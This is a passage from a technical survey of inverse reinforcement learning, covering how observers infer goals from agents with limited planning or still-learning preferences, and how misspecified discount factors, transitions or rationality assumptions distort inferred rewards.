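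The observer starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to want the silver or the gold. For an agent that wants the gold and plans fully, opening the door is worth 0, because the agent would get stuck, and fetching the key is worth 4 − 1 = 3. An optimal planner that wants the gold would never open the door, so an observer who assumes optimal planning rules out the gold when the agent opens the door on its first move. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, a full planner that wants the gold would open the door 5% of the time.

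Another observer also assumes Boltzmann noise, but allows a 50% chance that the agent's search stops before it notices that the second door needs its own key. An agent that misses this values opening the door at 4 and fetching the key at 3, so it opens the door 73% of the time. An agent that wants the silver also opens the door 73% of the time, however far it searches. The table shows the probability each observer assigns to the agent wanting the gold.

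| Assumption | After the agent opens the first door | After it walks past the silver |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal planning | 0% | No goal left |
| Full planning with Boltzmann noise | 6% | 64% |
| Boltzmann noise, and the search may have stopped early | 35% | 97% |

Someone who wanted the silver would take it 98% of the time, so walking past it is strong evidence that the agent doesn't want it. The first observer has already excluded the gold and now has to exclude the silver too. The second has to choose between two explanations that each require an unlikely mistake. The third has a good explanation, and now puts the probability that the agent's search stopped early at 95%, up from 50%. A helper who knew this could have pointed out the spare key.

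### Tests on failed plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a maze with three gems, locked doors, single-use keys and a similar trap. In one run, an agent seeking the blue gem walked past the door to the red gem, failed to pick up two keys it needed, and used its only key on the first door guarding the blue gem. The limited-search observer settled on the blue gem as the agent's goal at step 19, when the agent turned towards that door, two steps before it got stuck.

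A Boltzmann observer ended up favouring the red gem. Discounting gives a distant gem a lower present value, so the Boltzmann formula predicts less reliable movement towards it. Steps that would suit several gems therefore counted as evidence for the nearest one. Once the agent had used its key, it could no longer reach any gem. Every action was then worth the same under every goal, so the observer learned nothing more. A third method assumed that the agent could always reach its goal. After the agent got stuck, this method went back to treating all three gems as equally likely, although it had earlier ruled out red.

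The study also compared the observers on simulated agents, some optimal and some with limited search. The limited-search observer used the same search settings as the limited agents. One Boltzmann observer estimated action values across the whole environment. The other, called the oracle, was given in advance the situations the agents would visit, so it could concentrate its computation there. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's path.

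| Task | Possible goals | Limited search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Collecting gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing in two tasks, largely because its calculation of action values never converged. In the gem task it still took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for the limited-search observer. But the oracle beat limited search in all four tasks, so these results are mostly evidence that limited search takes less computation, not that it describes agents better.

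The better evidence for the model comes from unusual paths. Eight people watched ten runs, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the agent's goal as it moved. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search observer's and at 0.51 with the oracle's. In one run the agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed. The people's judgements and the limited-search observer's shifted immediately, while the oracle treated the retreat as a few random steps. This was a small pilot, and agreement with people doesn't show that the model's inferences are correct.

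The method remained fairly accurate under some wrong assumptions about the search. In the gem task, its accuracy was 73% on agents whose limited search matched the observer's assumed settings, 80% on optimal agents and 79% on the paths of five human participants. Accuracy fell to 53% when the agents searched much less than the observer assumed. In the block task, it fell from 87% to 43% when the agents used a cruder heuristic. Some of that loss is unavoidable because erratic behaviour contains less information about the goal.

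Some later work in this line drops the assumption of limited search. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers an agent's beliefs together with its goal, but models its actions as Boltzmann choices based on the estimated cost of the best plan.

### Estimating the budget

With many choices from the same agent, an observer can estimate how much it typically plans. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give each agent i its own distribution over budgets, pᵢ(k), and fit it together with the reward function by maximising

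Σ ln Σ pᵢ(k) π(a | s; R, k)

The outer sum is over the observed choices and the inner sum is over budgets. The observer has to simulate every budget, but this takes little more computation than simulating only the largest, because a search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a heuristic to value the places where the search stopped. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that fixed the depth at 20. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, although the agents also chose partly at random, so no method could have predicted every move. If their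 explanation is right, the search depths were easier to recover than the preferences, even though the observer knew exactly how the agents searched.

The gains on human data were much smaller. The data came from 46,994 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out. Here the budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. The method inferred that the weakest pairs described colours literally, while stronger pairs sometimes allowed for how the listener would interpret a word. With budgets fitted by skill level, it identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. It did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version when budgets were fitted by difficulty.

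In chess, the budget is the number of positions the player examines. The method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a rival model that varied how much players relied on search rather than intuition, and 42.1% for a model with no search. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The fitting did not impose that pattern, so the budgets probably measure something about how people think. But the chess model assumed that everyone wants to win, so the results do not show whether an observer can separate the effects of a player's budget from those of their goal.

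### Weak desire or shallow planning

Treating the agent's planning budget as unknown gives the observer another way to explain the same choices. Someone who passes up a distant prize may not want it, or may not have thought that far ahead. In the corridor, β is again 1.39, so an agent that ignores the late prize takes the early one 80% of the time. The table compares three agents as the late prize moves closer. The first does not value the late prize. The second values it at 3 and has γ = 0.9, but considers only prizes up to one step away. The third plans fully and values it at 9, but is very impatient, with γ = 0.3.

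| Distance of the late prize | Early choices: does not want it | Early choices: plans one step ahead | Early choices: impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Two steps | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| One step | 80% | 9% | 9% |

At three steps, the observer cannot tell the first two agents apart, however long they watch. Moving the prize closer distinguishes them, and also distinguishes shallow planning from impatience, because the shallow planner's behaviour changes abruptly when the prize comes within its planning horizon, while the impatient agent's changes gradually. However, if the shallow planner's horizon varies from one decision to the next, its average behaviour also changes gradually and is harder to tell from impatience.

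A cleaner test makes planning harder without making the goal more distant. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, the agent goes to the blue one. Neither weak desire nor impatience explains the switch, since the value and the delay have not changed. Boltzmann noise does not explain it either, because the formula depends on an action's value, not on how hard that value is to work out. A helper who recognised the cause could give the agent a hint at the first turning.

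Sometimes limited planning produces behavior that ordinary reward functions cannot fit. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, then fitted a standard IRL model that assumed full attention. They let the model add a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones, and also fitted the discount factor, β and a rate of random actions. The simulated driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted model crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The mismatch was detectable only because the researchers had restricted the form of the reward function. A reward function with a separate value for every action in every situation could have matched how often the driver took each action, as the trivial estimator always can.

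When they assumed the correct attention model and knew the rewards, they could infer the biases. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered biases about cones and ice well, but biases about parked cars less well, because the penalty for crashing was so large that drivers attended to parked cars regardless of bias. In scenes based on real traffic, about 12 minutes of simulated driving per agent was enough to recover three biases about other vehicles' movements. The objection concerns inferring rewards and attention together, which they have not yet done.

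The choice of task also affects how accurately an observer can infer a planning horizon. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who could reveal hidden payoffs in a branching tree, losing 1 for each, before choosing a path through it. Their planning horizon was 1, 2 or 3. In trees two levels deep, all three horizons produced the same behaviour, so the observer could only guess and was right 33% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% with three levels and 72% with six. Because the observer already knew the rewards, the study doesn't show how to tell a short horizon from a weak desire.

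The objection therefore holds for a single choice but weakens as the observer sees the same agent in tasks of varying difficulty. The observer still has to assume how the agent searches, and assuming the wrong heuristic can distort the inferred goal, as it did in the block task. The observer also learns nothing about a prize that lies beyond the agent's planning horizon in every task.

### Agents that are still learning

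Unlike the limited planners above, who know what they want, some agents are still learning their preferences. For example, someone new to a film service may not yet know whether they prefer thrillers or comedies, so some of their early choices are experiments. An observer who assumes the agent keeps the same policy throughout will mistake those experiments for preferences.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek and three colleagues at Berkeley, examines what an observer can infer from such a learner. After each action the learner sees the reward, while the observer sees only the action. The weaker of the paper's two assumptions is that the learner's average regret vanishes. Regret here means the learner's own loss compared with always taking the best action a*:

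Σ (R(a*) − R(aₜ)) ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T approaches 0 as the number of choices T grows

For example, if f(T) is √T, the learner loses at most 0.1 per choice on average over 100 choices and 0.01 over 10,000.

The observer can then find the best action by copying the learner. At each step it guesses that the learner's previous action is worth 1 and every other action 0, so it repeats that action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). With several situations, the observer copies the learner's most recent action in each one, and its total loss is at most the number of situations plus f(T).

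An observer may be unable to infer the sizes of the rewards, however long it watches. Suppose a learner with two options picks the first every time. It has no regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, or if both are ½. Its actions are the same in both cases, so in at least one of them the observer's guess about some reward must be wrong by at least 0.25. This is a worst case, since the learner happens to start with a best option and never tries the other. Many real learners experiment, but the assumption of vanishing average regret does not guarantee that they do.

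The stronger assumption is that the learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula using its current reward estimates, and that these estimates converge to the true rewards. The observer must also know β. It counts how often the learner has chosen each option and infers the differences in reward from the logarithms of those frequencies, as it would for an agent with a fixed policy.

A learner's early experimentation distorts these frequencies, but the distortion shrinks as the learner makes more choices. Suppose a learner picks two options equally often for 100 choices, then picks the better one 90% of the time. With β = 1, the true difference between the options is 2.20. The observer infers 1.82 after 1,000 choices and 2.15 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error shrinks at roughly the rate 1/√T. The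 guarantee is weaker when the learner rarely chooses some option.

In sequences of decisions, the same method recovers only differences in long-run value, so it still cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. The table lists the proven results for single choices and for sequences.

| What the observer wants to infer | Learner whose average regret vanishes | Learner that converges to Boltzmann choice |
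|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities of a Boltzmann agent with the true rewards | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Reward values (long-run values in sequences) | Impossible | Possible |

Guarantees for identifying the best action are only conjectured in settings where guarantees for estimating reward values are proved. For single choices, if the error in every reward is small, the observer can lose only a little by choosing the apparent best option. But this bound on the loss weakens when the learner neglects some option, while the conjectured guarantees do not depend on how often the learner picks each one. Proving the conjecture about choice probabilities would also settle the one about the best action.

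### Inferring what a bandit learner believes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to rewards that vary at random, as in a *bandit* problem, where an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines. Inferring the machines' average payoffs from a good learner's choices is slow, because the learner soon stops playing the poor machines. A bound that Guo and colleagues proved in 2022 implies that the error for a poor machine may shrink only as fast as 1/√(ln T), where T is the number of plays. Going from a thousand plays to a million lowers 1/√(ln T) by less than a third.

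Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore infer what the learner currently believes about the payoffs, whether or not it is true. Their learner resembles *Thompson sampling*, a method that picks each machine as often as it believes that machine to be the best. For each machine a, the learner has an estimate μₐ and an uncertainty σₐ, and picks it with probability

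q(a) = v((μₐ − c)/σₐ)

where v is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, and c is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since c is the same for every machine, it cancels when the observer inverts the formula and subtracts:

μₐ − μ_b = σₐ v⁻¹(q(a)) − σ_b v⁻¹(q(b))

The observer can calculate each σ without seeing any payoffs, because it depends only on the learner's prior uncertainty, the noise in the payoffs and the number of plays. If the noise has variance 1 and the learner's beliefs about the machines are independent, then σ² = 1/(1/σ₀² + N), where σ₀² is the prior variance and N is the number of plays.

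The observer also needs the choice probabilities, which a single choice does not reveal. Petriconi and colleagues mostly consider learners that update their beliefs only after a batch of plays, so the observer can estimate the probabilities by counting choices within each batch. Larger batches give better estimates but slow the learner down.

The inversion becomes very sensitive to small errors in the probabilities once the learner picks the same machine almost every time. If v is the normal cumulative distribution function, overestimating a probability of 70% by 0.9 percentage points changes v⁻¹ from 0.52 to 0.55, but the same error at 99% changes it from 2.33 to 3.09. The method therefore uses only rounds in which the learner picks a machine other than its eventual favourite and both machines still have a substantial chance of being picked. These rounds become rarer as the learner settles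 on its favourite.

A wrong assumption about the learner's prior also does the most harm in those informative early rounds. Suppose the learner has played two machines once each, its prior variance for both is 1, and it picks the first 70% of the time because it believes the first pays 0.74 more. An observer who assumes a prior variance of 4 for the first machine infers a difference of 0.84, an error of 13%. After 100 plays of each machine, the same wrong assumption causes an error of only 0.2%, because σ then depends almost entirely on the plays.

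Simulations with four machines showed the same pattern. Petriconi and colleagues gave the observer the exact choice probabilities and multiplied its assumed prior variance for one machine by factors from 0.25 to 4. The errors were largest early and generally fell over 2,000 plays. They were worst when the wrong prior was for the best machine, because the observer compares every other machine with that one.

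## How large an error a slightly wrong assumption can cause

Every behavioural model of a real agent is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Two mathematical studies reached different conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are optimistic that better models will bring better inferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

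### Measuring the error in a reward function

Suppose the observer assumes the behavioural model f while the agent actually follows g. Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust to misspecification* with g if, for all reward functions R and R′,

f(R′) = g(R) implies d(R′, R) ≤ ε

Here R is the true reward function, R′ is one that the observer might infer from the behaviour, and d measures the distance between them. The definition also requires that f is accurate to within ε when it is correct, and that it can explain every policy that g can produce.

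The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, is a poor choice for d. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot and the agent's preferences not at all. Skalse and Abate use the *STARC distance* instead, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. It first removes from each reward function everything that cannot affect the ranking. Of all the reward functions that differ from R only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between possible next situations without changing the average, it takes the one with the smallest numbers overall. It then divides that reward function by its own size, so that only the proportions remain. Calling the result s(R),

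d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary size of a list of numbers.

One example is a person who repeatedly chooses between tea, coffee and juice. Shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards here, so the first step subtracts their average. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1, 0 and 1, and dividing these by their size gives −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The table compares this person with four others.

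| Rewards for tea, coffee and juice | Ordinary distance from 0, 1, 2 | STARC distance from 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 35.3 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.83 | 1 |

The first person has the same preferences as the original and the last has the opposite ones, but the last is much closer to the original by ordinary distance. The third does not care what they drink. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is always exactly 0.5 from one that does not, so 0.5 is a useful benchmark. If an observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, their guarantee is no better than that of an observer who concludes nothing.

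The STARC distance also bounds worst-case regret from above and below. If someone switches to a policy that scores at least as high under R₂, the loss under R₁ is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. For some such switch, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same two quantities. Any other measure with both properties matches the STARC distance up to constant factors.

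### Why a wrong β is harmless, and when it is not

Apart from potential shaping, an error in β only rescales the inferred rewards. Rescaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the STARC distance is 0 however wrong β is.

In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy model that still lets the observer infer the exact ranking of policies. The error in β may depend on the reward function, for instance if people with stronger preferences choose more carefully, but it has to be the same in every situation. If someone is careful at work and careless at home, an observer who assumes a single β will exaggerate how much they care about work.

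An observer who only wants to know the best policy can tolerate a larger error in the assumed model. For this purpose, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, such as one that chooses the best action 70% of the time and picks evenly among the others. A maximum causal entropy agent does not qualify, since it may favour an action just for leaving more options open, as with the door to the room with two prizes. The optimal model tolerates no error by either standard.

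In the two-prize example, fixing the early prize at 1 ruled out this rescaling. With β = 5, the inferred value of the late prize was 0.99. An observer who assumed β = 1 and could choose both values could have inferred 5 and 4.96, which are the same preferences on a larger scale. Because the early prize had to be worth 1, this observer had to subtract 4 from its value. To keep the predicted choices the same, they also had to subtract 4/0.729 = 5.49 from the late prize, which left −0.53. This subtraction is a form of potential shaping. It made no difference in the corridor, but it did when a helper could hand over either prize immediately.

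### A slightly wrong discount factor

Rescaling cannot correct for a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's γ differs from the agent's by any amount, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

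The example has three places. An agent can go from the start to the destination directly or take a detour through the third place. We can change any reward function by adding γ₁x to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracting x from the reward for the second, where γ₁ is a discount factor and x is any number. An agent with discount factor γ₁ discounts the second leg once, so the two changes cancel. For an agent with discount factor γ₂, the value of the detour changes by (γ₁ − γ₂)x. The table shows the result for γ₁ = 0.95, x = 100 and β = 1.

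| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight there | 1 | 1 |
| First leg of the detour | 0 | 95 |
| Second leg of the detour | 1 | −99 |
| Value of the detour at γ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Value of the detour at γ = 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.90 |
| How often an agent with γ = 0.95 goes straight there | 51% | 51% |
| How often an agent with γ = 0.90 goes straight there | 52% | 0.7% |

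At γ = 0.95 the direct route is slightly better under both sets of rewards, but at γ = 0.90 the detour is much better under the altered rewards. A much smaller gap in γ can also cause this reversal. At γ = 0.949 the detour is worth 1.05 under the altered rewards, still more than the direct route, and a larger x would produce the same reversal with an even smaller gap.

A helper who acts on the inferred rewards also needs a discount factor γ, which cannot match both the agent's and the observer's if those differ. Suppose two agents both have a γ of 0.95, and each has one of the two sets of rewards. They behave identically but need different help from a helper whose γ is 0.90, as in the gym example.

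Suppose instead that the agent and the helper both use a γ of 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.95. The two agents then behave very differently, but the two sets of rewards are equivalent under the observer's model, so the observer may choose one that misleads the helper. If the agent is a maximum causal entropy agent, the observer can avoid this by using the trivial estimator, R = ln π. It fits the policy whatever γ the observer assumes, and therefore ranks policies correctly at the agent's own γ. However, its predictions can fail when the environment changes, as they did for the walker after the landslide.

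### A slightly wrong transition function

The same thing happens if the observer is wrong about where the agent thinks its actions lead. Skalse and Abate's proof relies on rewards that depend on both the action and the next situation. Their example uses an agent moving around a grid. In a slippery version of the grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly.

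One reward function might give 1 for moving straight right and 1 for each of the two diagonal movements, while another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, and with suitable rewards for the other directions, they produce the same behaviour throughout that grid. On a grid that is not slippery, the agent always moves straight, so the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it. An observer who learned the rewards from an agent on the slippery grid could not tell which way to go on the non-slippery one.

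A smaller mistake about the transition function does not give a better guarantee. If the assumed and true transition functions differ for even one action in one situation, a reward function can include huge rewards that cancel on average under one of them but not quite under the other.

These results about γ and T hold for ordinary agents too. For every true reward function, there is another that ranks policies very differently but is indistinguishable from it under the observer's or the agent's model. The second reward function is unusual, however, because it often has to contain large rewards that almost exactly cancel.

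### Slightly wrong action probabilities

Observers estimate a policy from a limited number of choices, so they never know it exactly. Even a correct behavioural model is therefore useful only if a small error in the policy leads to a small error in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate show that this requires reward functions that are far apart to always produce policies that are far apart. They then prove that no continuous behavioural model meets this condition, whatever STARC distance below 1 counts as far apart for reward functions. A model is continuous if small changes in the rewards produce small changes in the policy, as in the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models.

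The counterexample is two people who are almost indifferent between tea and coffee. One values tea 0.01 more than coffee, and the other values coffee 0.01 more than tea. With β = 1, the first picks tea 50.25% of the time and the second picks it 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, so the STARC distance between them is 1, but an observer would need more than 100,000 choices to tell the two people apart with 95% reliability.

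Excluding reward functions with very small numbers is not enough, because one can add a large reward that affects no choice. Suppose the first person values tea at 10.01 and coffee at 10, and the second values tea at 10 and coffee at 10.01. Neither reward function is small, and both people behave as before.

This result is less worrying than the other two. It depends on an agent with almost nothing at stake, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such agents may be unlikely. The STARC distance also measures error relative to what the agent has at stake. Serving coffee to someone who prefers tea by 0.01 gives them the worst possible outcome, but leaves them only 0.01 worse off.

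An observer can restore a guarantee by assuming a minimum and a maximum size for the differences that do affect choices. The maximum matters because very strong preferences are also hard to tell apart. Someone who values tea, coffee and juice at 100, 0 and −100 nearly always picks tea, and so does someone who values them at 100, −100 and 0.

### A bound on the average error

Hong and colleagues describe the agent's goal with a list of parameters θ and assume that enough correct data would identify them. They measure the error in the inferred goal by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the *KL divergence* between the true action probabilities g and the assumed ones f:

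D = Σ g(a | s) ln(g(a | s) / f(a | s))

The sum is over actions, and D is measured in nats. If a model predicts that someone will choose tea 70% of the time and they actually choose it 80% of the time, D is 0.026 nats.

The paper's first theorem concerns environments with continuous actions. For any data set from such an environment and any assumed model, there is an agent whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, but for which the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half of the largest possible squared distance between two parameter settings.

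For example, an agent might pick a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if its preference parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, and the agent follows that model with one exception. When θ is below 0.001, the agent is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose numbers in a tiny interval around 1. If the observer sees the agent choose 1 once, they conclude that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0. Yet the agent's actual policy can be almost the same as the one the observer assumes, because if the interval is one trillionth wide, the agent chooses a number inside it less than 0.1% of the time.

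Hong and colleagues consider this kind of case unlikely in practice, with good reason. The agent's bias has to coincide exactly with the actions in the data set. The theorem also counts the data set as typical because each observed action has a higher probability density than any other action, but nearly every data set this agent produced would differ from it.

Their second theorem is positive. It requires the policies to be *strongly log-concave* in the parameters, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. In that case

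average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average D

where D is averaged over the situations the agent actually visits and calculated at its true parameters. With plentiful data the reasoning is short. The observer picks the parameters that fit best. The true parameters fit worse than these by at most D, and strong log-concavity means that parameters at a distance x from the best ones must fit worse by at least cx²/2. So x² is at most 2D/c.

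In the tea drinker's case, let θ be how much more the person values tea than coffee. The true θ is 0.85, which under the observer's model would lead them to choose tea 70% of the time. They actually choose it 80% of the time, so the observer infers a θ of 1.39, an error of 0.54. For a choice between two options, the rate of curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing tea. If the observer considers only values of θ that keep p between 10% and 90%, c is 0.09 and the theorem limits the error to 0.76. If they allow p to range from 1% to 99%, c falls to 0.0099 and the limit rises to 2.3. The guarantee is therefore weak for agents whose choices might be almost certain, even though such agents are often the easiest to predict.

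Log-concavity means roughly that once raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid example that violates this, in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent go up cannot tell whether θ is low or high, and a small error in the model could shift the estimate from one range to the other. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could make a catastrophic mistake without knowing it.

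### What the bound implies for a wrong discount factor

Hong and colleagues also calculate how large D can be when the only mistake is in the discount factor. If the observer assumes γ₁ and the agent's is γ₂, then

average D ≤ 2 × A × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where A is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the bound is

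2 × 4 × 1 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 80 nats

An observer who assigned each of the four actions a probability of 25% would have a D of at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The bound on D therefore allows the model to be far worse than uniform guessing. With γ₁ = 0.95, the bound falls below 1.39 nats only if the agent's discount factor is within about 0.0004 of the observer's. Bounding the error in θ also requires multiplying this bound by 2/c.

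The corresponding bound for wrong beliefs about transitions is just as loose. With the same actions and rewards and γ = 0.95, it equals 3,200 nats times the largest error in the transition probabilities, where each error is summed over next situations. An error of 0.01 gives 32 nats. The true divergence may be much smaller than either bound, but establishing that requires experiments.

### Tests on grids and a landing game

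In their first experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated an agent crossing an 8-by-4 grid with lava, walls, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. On 30% of moves, the agent went in a direction it had not chosen. The observer knew everything about the grid except the goal's value, which it estimated by searching between 1 and 4. The agent had one of two biases. It either underestimated how often its moves would go astray, and so took the dangerous route to the goal too readily, or had too low a discount factor, and so settled for the waypoint. In all three versions of the grid, small divergences between the agent and the observer's model of it led to small errors in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

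The same pattern appeared in the second set of experiments, which used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations of an agent that misjudged the power of its engines or had not finished learning to play.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed this imitation policy with a near-optimal one. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation policy's share grew, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the position.

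These results support the optimistic view only within narrow limits. The observer always had to find only one number and knew the environment's other rewards. In the grids, fixing the waypoint at 1 ruled out both rescaling and the kind of shaping that makes a wrong γ so damaging. In the test with human data, the observer's model improved by mixing in more of the policy it was meant to predict. Researchers trying to improve a model of people don't have that policy to mix in, and their changes may correct one bias while making another worse. Skalse and Abate cite simulations by Chan and colleagues in which errors were also smaller with less misspecification, but large when the model was badly wrong.

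### Why the conclusions differ

The two groups' theorems are compatible because they answer different questions.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues (positive result) |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer does not know | In the main results, the reward for every action in every situation | Parameters that correct data would identify |
| Which goals the result covers | All of them, including the worst case | The agent's actual goal, averaged over data sets |
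| Error in the behavioural model | Any difference in γ, T or the policy | Average KL divergence in the situations the agent visits |
| Error in the inferred goal | STARC distance, which limits regret | Squared distance between parameters |

The size of the error depends most on the number of unknowns. In the example with three places, suppose the observer knows that going straight there is worth 1 and the first leg of the detour is worth 0, but doesn't know that the second leg is worth 1. If the agent's discount factor γ is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.95, the observer infers that the second leg is worth 0.90/0.95 = 0.947, an error of about 5%. If γ were 0.949, the error would be 0.1%. The altered rewards of 95 and −99 are no longer possible, and a smaller mistake about γ causes a smaller error, as Hong and colleagues would expect. The error still grows with delay. If the reward came after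 ten steps instead of one, the observer would underestimate it by 42%.

The choice of distance matters too. Two people's parameters can be a tiny squared distance apart even when their preferences are opposite, as with the two people who barely care about tea. Hong and colleagues chose squared distance because they could not bound the loss from acting on the inferred rewards in an unknown environment, where the transitions might magnify a small error in those rewards, so their positive theorem does not limit regret. Skalse and Abate also object that real data rarely determine a unique reward function, and that it is unclear how often strong log-concavity holds.

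The negative results are the relevant ones for an observer who wants to recover an agent's whole reward function. Hong and colleagues' results are a better guide when the observer knows most of the goal and needs to estimate a few parameters, provided that they are the right ones.

### Restrictions that could restore a guarantee

In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate consider which restrictions on the reward function would help. If rewards depend only on the situation and the action, the observer can no longer confuse the two reward functions in the slippery grid. But potential shaping still depends on the transition function, so this restriction alone would not have helped the observer who assumed that the walker knew about the landslide. If the agent wants only one thing, so that a single transition carries all the reward, shaping becomes impossible too. These restrictions work only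 if the true reward function satisfies them and the observer considers only reward functions that do. Even then, the observer may not recover the exact ranking of policies.

Another approach is to seek a guarantee that holds with high probability. If 95% of agents have simple goals, and the observer always chooses a simple explanation when one fits, a guarantee for simple goals applies to at least 95% of agents. The resulting confidence depends on an assumption about the form of the goal, namely how common simple goals are.

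Limiting the size of the rewards helps with a wrong discount factor. For a maximum causal entropy agent, the formula from Cao and colleagues implies that the inferred rewards equal the true ones plus a harmless shaping term plus

(γ₂ − γ₁) Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where γ₁ is the assumed discount factor, γ₂ is the agent's, and v(s′) is the long-run value that the observer attributes to the next situation. In the example with three places, the altered rewards imply a value of −99 at the stopping place, so this term is −0.05 × −99 = 4.95, which is the whole difference between 0.95 and 5.90. If no reward is larger than 1 and γ₁ is 0.95, long-run values cannot exceed 20, leaving aside the entropy bonus. An error of 0.001 in γ then distorts a reward by at most 0.02. An error of 0.05 can distort it by 1, as much as the largest reward, so the guarantee is useful only if the observer already knows γ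 quite precisely.

The anchors that Rawat and Rust describe also rule out large rewards that cancel each other, but a false anchor causes its own error, as it did with firms' scrap values.

### Later work

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) responds to both groups' negative results by learning the behavioural model from data instead of assuming one. The data are a collection of demonstrations from agents, so the method must instead assume that the agent the observer wants to understand behaves in the same way as those agents.

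Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a positive guarantee for a restricted problem in which the observer chooses where to collect data. They assume a maximum causal entropy agent with a known β, whose rewards are a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the observer chooses an environment from a fixed set and watches the agent there. It first goes through the environments in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function it knows least about. After the first phase, the loss from acting on the inferred rewards in any environment of the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Outside the set, some error may remain however long the observer watches. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations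 than the alternatives to learn rewards that transferred equally well.

Villin and colleagues also analyse what happens if the behavioural model is wrong. They assume that the agent behaves exactly as a correctly modelled agent with slightly different rewards would. The guarantee then holds with one extra term, which is proportional to the agent's own loss from behaving that way, and no amount of data removes it. A wrong β is one such case. The extra loss grows with the square of the relative error, so it is 25 times as large when the agent's β is 50% above the assumed value as when it is 10% above. A wrong β is harmless to the ranking of policies, but it matters here because the analysis counts the entropy bonus as part of the agent's reward. A policy that is too random or too predictable therefore loses some reward even if it favours the right actions.

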